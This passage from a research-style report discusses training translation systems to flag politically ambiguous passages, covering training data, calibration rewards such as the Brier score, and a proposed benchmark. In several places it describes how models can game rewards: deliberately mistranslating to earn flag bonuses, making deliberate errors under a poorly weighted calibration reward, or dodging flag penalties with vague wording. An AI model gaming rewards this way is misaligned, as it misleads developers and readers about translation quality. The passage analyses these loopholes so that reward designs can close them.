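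Nobody appears to have published a translator trained to flag political passages. The closest work is on gender. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to include both the masculine and feminine forms of a word in one translation. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", the Spanish has three slots: *El secretario / La secretaria*, *enojado / enojada* and *el jefe / la jefa*. Special tokens mark where each slot begins and ends. The model also learns which English word controls each slot, so a reader who picks a female secretary gets the feminine "angry" too. A single output therefore gives the reader four possible translations.

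The same format could hold "thanked / dismissed", but political double meanings are harder to handle than gender because no program can list them all. Gендered alternatives are nearly always masculine and feminine versions of one word, so a program can produce training examples in bulk. Garg and colleagues made about 50,000 sentence pairs per language pair this way.

### Examples to learn from

A model can learn when to flag from *matched pairs*, sentences that differ only in whether the context settles the meaning. The invented headline about the minister and the investigator has these versions:

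- *Le ministre aurait remercié l'enquêteur.* (thanked or dismissed)
- *Le ministre aurait remercié l'enquêteur pour son aide.* (thanked, "for his help")
- *Le ministre aurait remercié l'enquêteur, qui a vidé son bureau.* (dismissed, since he "cleared out his office")

Every version of the headline needs "reportedly", but only the one without added context needs a second verb. *That was the last straw, we need more* (2023) used similar sets of English idioms to test whether translators respond to context. ChatGPT adapted its English-to-Chinese translation correctly for 76% of the idioms and PaLM 2 for 72%. The dedicated translation models did much worse, with 34.5% for NLLB and 11.5% for OPUS-MT. A model that ignores the added context will have no basis for flagging one version and not another.

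If the clarifying context in matched pairs always comes as an extra phrase, the model may learn to flag sentences just because they are short. Some examples should therefore include an extra phrase that doesn't resolve the ambiguity, such as *lundi matin* ("on Monday morning"). Others should put the clarifying information several paragraphs earlier, as real articles often do.

Developers could also look for naturally occurring examples. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) includes a rubric that scores a sentence from 0 to 3 for how much its pronouns, word meanings and logical links depend on context. A 3 for word meaning means that a translator without the context would probably choose the wrong sense. The rubric doesn't measure how much an error would matter, so a pronoun in a recipe can score as high as one in an accusation.

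The right label also depends on the model. Tang and colleagues argue that a model can act only on the readings it has learned. If it has never learned that *remercier* can mean "dismiss", training it to flag the headline may teach it to invent second meanings. A developer can test whether it has learned this meaning by having it translate the version about the cleared-out office. If the model still writes "thanked", it needs training on that meaning before it is trained to flag the headline.

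Planted errors are easier to produce in quantity, but they differ from the mistakes translation systems make on their own. Chopra and colleagues planted errors in names for SynCED by telling GPT-4o to "corrupt, drop, or replace" them. *A Commonsense-Infused Language-Agnostic Learning Framework for Enhancing Prediction of Political Polarity* (2022) lists several real mistakes from Slovenian headlines. "Počivalšek: Janša left nothing for SMC" came out as "Resting place: Janša SMC did not leave anything" because the software translated a minister's surname as an ordinary noun. GPT-4o would more likely have replaced the surname with another surname.

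A detector trained on planted errors may also learn to recognise the style of the model that planted them. In SynCED, GPT-4o edited only the bad translations, so wording typical of GPT-4o is a clue that a translation is bad. This may partly explain why XLM-R, a small language model, scored an MCC of 0.82 on SynCED but 0.46 on the real errors in WMT-21. Having GPT-4o reword some of the good translations without changing their meaning would make its wording a less useful clue.

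Training data can also come from several professional translations of the same passage. If four translators write "thanked" and two write "dismissed", that split is the label, so nobody has to decide whether the French is ambiguous. When Sarti and colleagues used marks from only one of their six editors, the ranking of error-detection methods could depend on which editor they chose. Using marks from more editors largely solved this.

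However, disagreement often reflects style. In Lerner and Yvon's collection of European Parliament speeches, a member says in German *In Europa gibt es die Pressefreiheit*, "there is freedom of the press in Europe". The English version is "we have freedom of the press", and the French means "the press is free". A program that counted different wordings would mark this sentence as doubtful, though its meaning is clear. The program should group the translations by meaning before counting them, as semantic entropy does.

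Agreement can mislead too, because translators may share a habit or copy one another. The Parliament sometimes translates through a third language, and one earlier collection is based on the assumption that it has done so for everything since 2004. If the English version uses "thanked", the Lithuanian and Greek translators may simply have followed it.

Lerner and Yvon's data cleaning adds another bias. They kept a sentence only if it matched exactly one sentence in every other language and scored at least 0.8 for similarity. Together with other filters, this removed about 76% of the material. The filtering makes sense for comparing parties, but translators are more likely to split or rephrase a sentence that is hard to translate. A developer looking for passages to flag should therefore search the discarded sentences too.

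### Copying, preferences and rewards

In *supervised training*, a model learns to reproduce examples of good flagged translations. It is the simplest method and may be the best for calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on seven tasks with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Supervised training gave well-calibrated confidence, whereas training on rewards or preferences made the model overconfident. The paper recommends following reward or preference training with another round of supervised training to restore calibration.

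A model trained on examples also learns how often they contain a flag. If half of the training passages have one, the model may flag far too much of an ordinary newspaper, so the examples should include many passages without flags.

*Preference training* takes two responses to the same request and makes the model more likely to produce the one that judges prefer. A judge who knows no French will probably prefer "The minister thanked the investigator" to a version with a note, because nothing in the sentence looks wrong. Judges therefore need to know both languages, or at least what the version without the note leaves out.

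In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own translations and a program rewards or penalises them. To get honest estimates of risk, the program can use a *proper scoring rule*, under which a model does best on average by reporting the true probability. A common one is the *Brier score*:

cost = (r − o)²

Here r is the reported chance of error, and o is 1 if the translation is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose the true chance of error is 0.3:

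| Reported chance | Cost if wrong (30% of cases) | Cost if right (70% of cases) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

If the true chance is p and the translator reports r, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest when r equals p. When the true chance is 0.3, the translator therefore does best by reporting 0.3.

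A model trained on the Brier score alone can avoid any penalty by writing a translation that is certainly wrong and reporting a 100% chance of error. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) closed this loophole by adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and reports a 30% chance of error then receives 0.49 on average (0.7 for correctness minus a Brier penalty of 0.21), compared with 0 for a deliberate mistake.

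They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE was 0.03. Prompting the model trained the ordinary way to reason about its uncertainty lowered the ECE only to 0.34.

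The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar material. Across six other question sets, the ECE averaged 0.21, better than the 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning but still high. A translator trained this way on general news could be similarly miscalibrated on political speeches. The program also marked an answer right only if it exactly matched a stored one. Translation has no such answer key, so a bilingual person or another model would have to judge each output, and the reward would be only as reliable as those judgements.

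In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that combining correctness and the Brier score in the reward is safe only if the Brier score counts no more than correctness. Suppose it counts double, and the model has a 30% chance of translating a hard sentence correctly. An honest attempt reported with 30% confidence earns an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, so the model does better by making a deliberate mistake and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues found models exploiting loopholes of this kind on ordinary datasets.

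The Brier score also barely penalizes errors in the small risks that matter for accusations. If the true risk is 2% and the model reports 0.2%, the expected penalty rises by 0.018², or about 0.0003. Reporting 50% when the true risk is 30% adds 0.04, over a hundred times as much. Training will therefore mostly correct errors in the middle of the range.

One of Tan and colleagues' alternatives would suit accusations better. It gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence. Reporting 0.2% instead of 2% lowers the average reward by about 0.028, and reporting 50% instead of 30% lowers it by 0.047, so the rule penalizes the two mistakes similarly. In experiments on question answering and mathematics, rewards of this type tended to make models underconfident compared with other schemes, which is the safer error for a quoted accusation.

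### Making likelihood track quality

Wu and colleagues took a different approach, training a translation model so that the probabilities it gives its own translations reflect their quality. For each of about 2,000 English sentences, they collected 16 translations from GPT-4o mini. Comet Kiwi scored them, and the model learned to give higher probabilities to the better ones. The main part of the training loss is

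loss = −(1/k) × sum of [(zᵢ − average z) / spread of z] × [(qᵢ − average q) / spread of q]

where k is the number of translations, zᵢ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to translation i, and qᵢ is its quality score. The fraction and sum together make up the *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 when the two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step.

The translations also improved. Bilingual speakers rated 200 English-to-Chinese translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.77 for a standard version of the model to 5.49 for the new version, which won 106 comparisons and lost 32. For English to German, the larger trained model's probabilities agreed with expert ratings better than Comet Kiwi's scores did. A service could therefore get a quality estimate from the translation model at almost no extra cost.

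The model learns from Comet Kiwi's judgements, which is a drawback for flagging. If Comet Kiwi rates "The minister embezzled funds" as highly as the version with "allegedly", the training will make the model more confident in a false report. The loss also ignores the absolute size of the probabilities, so a high probability can mean that a translation is better than the alternatives without meaning that it is 95% likely to be right. Developers would still have to recalibrate the model for each language pair.

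### Rewarding useful questions

A reward can take into account how useful each flag is. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used a reward that did this for questions about software problems. They removed details from bug descriptions and trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for the missing information before another model attempted a repair. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full description.

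| Method | Problems solved | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full description supplied | 41.6% | not needed |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three problems out of 250. The more convincing gain is that it asked 41% fewer questions.

A question earned more reward if the description didn't already answer it, if it was specific to the problem, if the user could answer it, and if it sought information that tends to help. A set of questions that failed an early check got nothing for the later ones. Each check blocked a different way to earn reward with unhelpful questions. Without the first, a model could read that a program had failed with exit code 1 and still earn reward by asking for the exit code. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues dropped the check for whether the user could answer, the success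 rate fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions.

This applies directly when the person using the translator wrote the text. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), whose tasks include translation, found that language models can use the answers to clarifying questions to improve their responses. Readers of foreign news can't answer such questions, so a reward for notes would need a different check, such as whether the source supports the note. The other checks need little change. A good note adds something the English doesn't show, refers to the particular word, and covers a difference that matters. "This verb may have several meanings" would fail because it is generic.

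### Why a flag needs a price

If a reward counts only the passages a model catches, the best strategy is to flag everything. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences need a flag, and each one caught earns 10 points. The table compares scores with and without a charge of 1 point per flag:

| Strategy | Flags | Caught | No charge | Charge of 1 per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | −800 |
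| Flag selectively | 30 | 15 | 150 | 120 |
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, flagging a passage increases the expected reward only if the chance that the flag is needed exceeds 1 in 10. Raising the reward for flagging accusations lowers that threshold, so the training can reflect the stakes.

A bonus for flagging errors creates a worse incentive, because the model could mistranslate an easy sentence on purpose, flag it and collect 9 points. Bonuses are therefore suitable only for flagging ambiguities and forced choices that people have already marked in the source, since the model can't create more of those.

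For errors, developers could adapt a scoring scheme that Tan and colleagues analyse for questions a model may decline to answer. A flagged translation would score 0, an unflagged correct one 1, and an unflagged wrong one −t / (1 − t). The model would score higher on average without the flag only if its chance of being right were above t. For the weather report, with its 20% risk threshold, t is 0.8 and the penalty is 4 points. For the accusation, t is 0.995 and the penalty is 199 points. Flagging everything scores 0, and no deliberate mistake scores more than an honest translation. But with a penalty of 199, one rare mistake cancels the points from 199 correct unflagged translations, so training would be erratic without a very large number of accusations.

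Penalizing a model for each flag can also teach it to get around the penalty. It might put four warnings into one long note, or avoid choosing between readings by writing something vague, such as "The minister dealt with the investigator". Basing the penalty on the number of words in the notes would discourage long ones, but human reviewers would have to check for vague translations.

### A test for political passages

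No published benchmark appears to test whether translation systems flag politically sensitive passages. The recipe experiment by Gorovaia and colleagues comes closest, but the ambiguity it tests is in the user's request. Some benchmarks may exclude political text. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) includes a screening prompt that labels a text sensitive on "any suspicion" of political content, hate speech or personal information, presumably to exclude it.

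The test described here is therefore a proposal. Researchers have tried its main parts separately, but not together. It would consist of small sets of sentences, such as these:

| Kind | Needs a flag | Close control | Names to swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote, into French | "We will not blink," the French minister said in French. | "We will not blink," the British minister said in English. | The minister's party |
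| Insult, from French | *Le député a traité la ministre de potiche.* | *Le député a offert une potiche à la ministre.* | The parties of the two politicians |
| Allegation, from French | *Le ministre aurait remercié l'enquêteur.* | The same, with *pour son aide* | The minister's party |
| Disputed name, into Chinese | "The ship passed the Senkaku Islands." | "The ship passed the Canary Islands." | The ship's country |

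A *potiche* is a decorative vase. Calling a female minister a *potiche* means that she is there for show and has no power, and no single English word conveys all of this. In the control sentence, a member of parliament gives her an actual vase. A system that flags both sentences is reacting to the word itself rather than to its use as an insult.

Each set would also contain a plain sentence, such as "The minister arrived on Monday", and every sentence would appear in two versions with the names swapped, making six sentences per set. With 100 sets of each kind, one translation direction would need 2,400 sentences. A first version could cover French, Chinese, Kannada and Dhivehi, each into and out of English, for 19,200 sentences. A pilot with a quarter of the sets would need 4,800.

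Native speakers should write the Kannada and Dhivehi test sentences from scratch, because a writer translating from English might never use forms such as *-ante*, an ending that can mark hearsay in Kannada. For disputed places, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) lists territories and the countries that claim them, with names in 49 languages. But machine translation produced those names, so people would have to check them. Otherwise a translation system's choice of name would count as the correct answer.

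Swapping names isolates their effect because, as *Bias Beyond English* (2023) explains, if only one thing in the input changes, any systematic change in the output must come from it. The sentence must also remain plausible after the swap. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) rejected a sentence about Angela Merkel negotiating a coalition with the Social Democrats because it would make no sense with a foreign politician in her place. Invented ministers avoid most such problems. A third version with an invented party would show whether a real party's name adds or suppresses flags.

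The writers should avoid selecting for sentences that current systems fail on, since this would exaggerate how often systems miss a passage. Zouhar and colleagues selected sentences this way to make the *Last Translation Benchmark* difficult. The test also needs a random sample of real speeches, posts and articles, labelled by several bilingual people, to measure how often passages need flags in practice.

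### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed passages | Share of passages needing a flag that get none |
| False alarms | Share of controls and plain sentences that get one |
| Calibration | ECE for each translation direction separately |
| Accuracy of the note | Share of notes that satisfy written rules |
| Equality under swaps | Pairs in which only one version gets a flag |
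| Reader understanding | How close readers' answers are to those of people who read the original |

A single combined score would hide too much, since a system can avoid missing any sentence by flagging all of them. The test also makes flags look more reliable than they would be in use, because a third of its sentences need a flag. If a system catches 80% of those sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 89% of its flags are right. In a newspaper where only 2% of sentences need a flag, 25% of its flags would be right. For the same reason, developers should measure calibration on the random sample of real text.

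A system should pass without a flag if it finds an English wording that keeps both meanings, as the human translator of the Latin oracle did in German. When a system misses a passage, its translation of the matched versions helps to explain why. If it writes "dismissed" for the investigator who cleared out his office, it can recognize the second meaning but failed to mention it.

Notes need pass-or-fail rules like those in the *Last Translation Benchmark*. For the headline, the note must give "dismissed" as a possible meaning and must not say the minister abused his power. A language model could apply the rules to thousands of notes, and bilingual people could check a sample from each translation direction.

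For the swaps, the important sentences are those flagged for one party only. If 30 sentences are flagged only when the minister belongs to party A, and 14 only when the minister belongs to party B, McNemar's statistic is 16² / 44, or 5.8. This is above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tester should also run identical sentences twice, because a model that samples its output may add or drop a flag even without a swap.

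None of these measures shows that flags help anyone, so the last part of the test needs readers. French speakers would read the original passages and answer questions such as "Does the writer vouch for this claim?" and "How insulting was the remark?" English speakers who know no French would answer the same questions after reading a translation with no flag, a general disclaimer or specific flags. The flags work if they bring the English speakers' answers closer to the French speakers'. If each reader answers one question, detecting a rise in matching answers from 50% to 60% takes about 390 readers per group.

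To test the flags on partisan readers, the researchers should recruit supporters and opponents of the party named in each passage and ask them, a day after they read the translation, what the minister did. If opponents who read "reportedly thanked (or dismissed)" remember only that the minister fired an investigator, the flag has made their understanding worse, even if the system passes every other part of the test.
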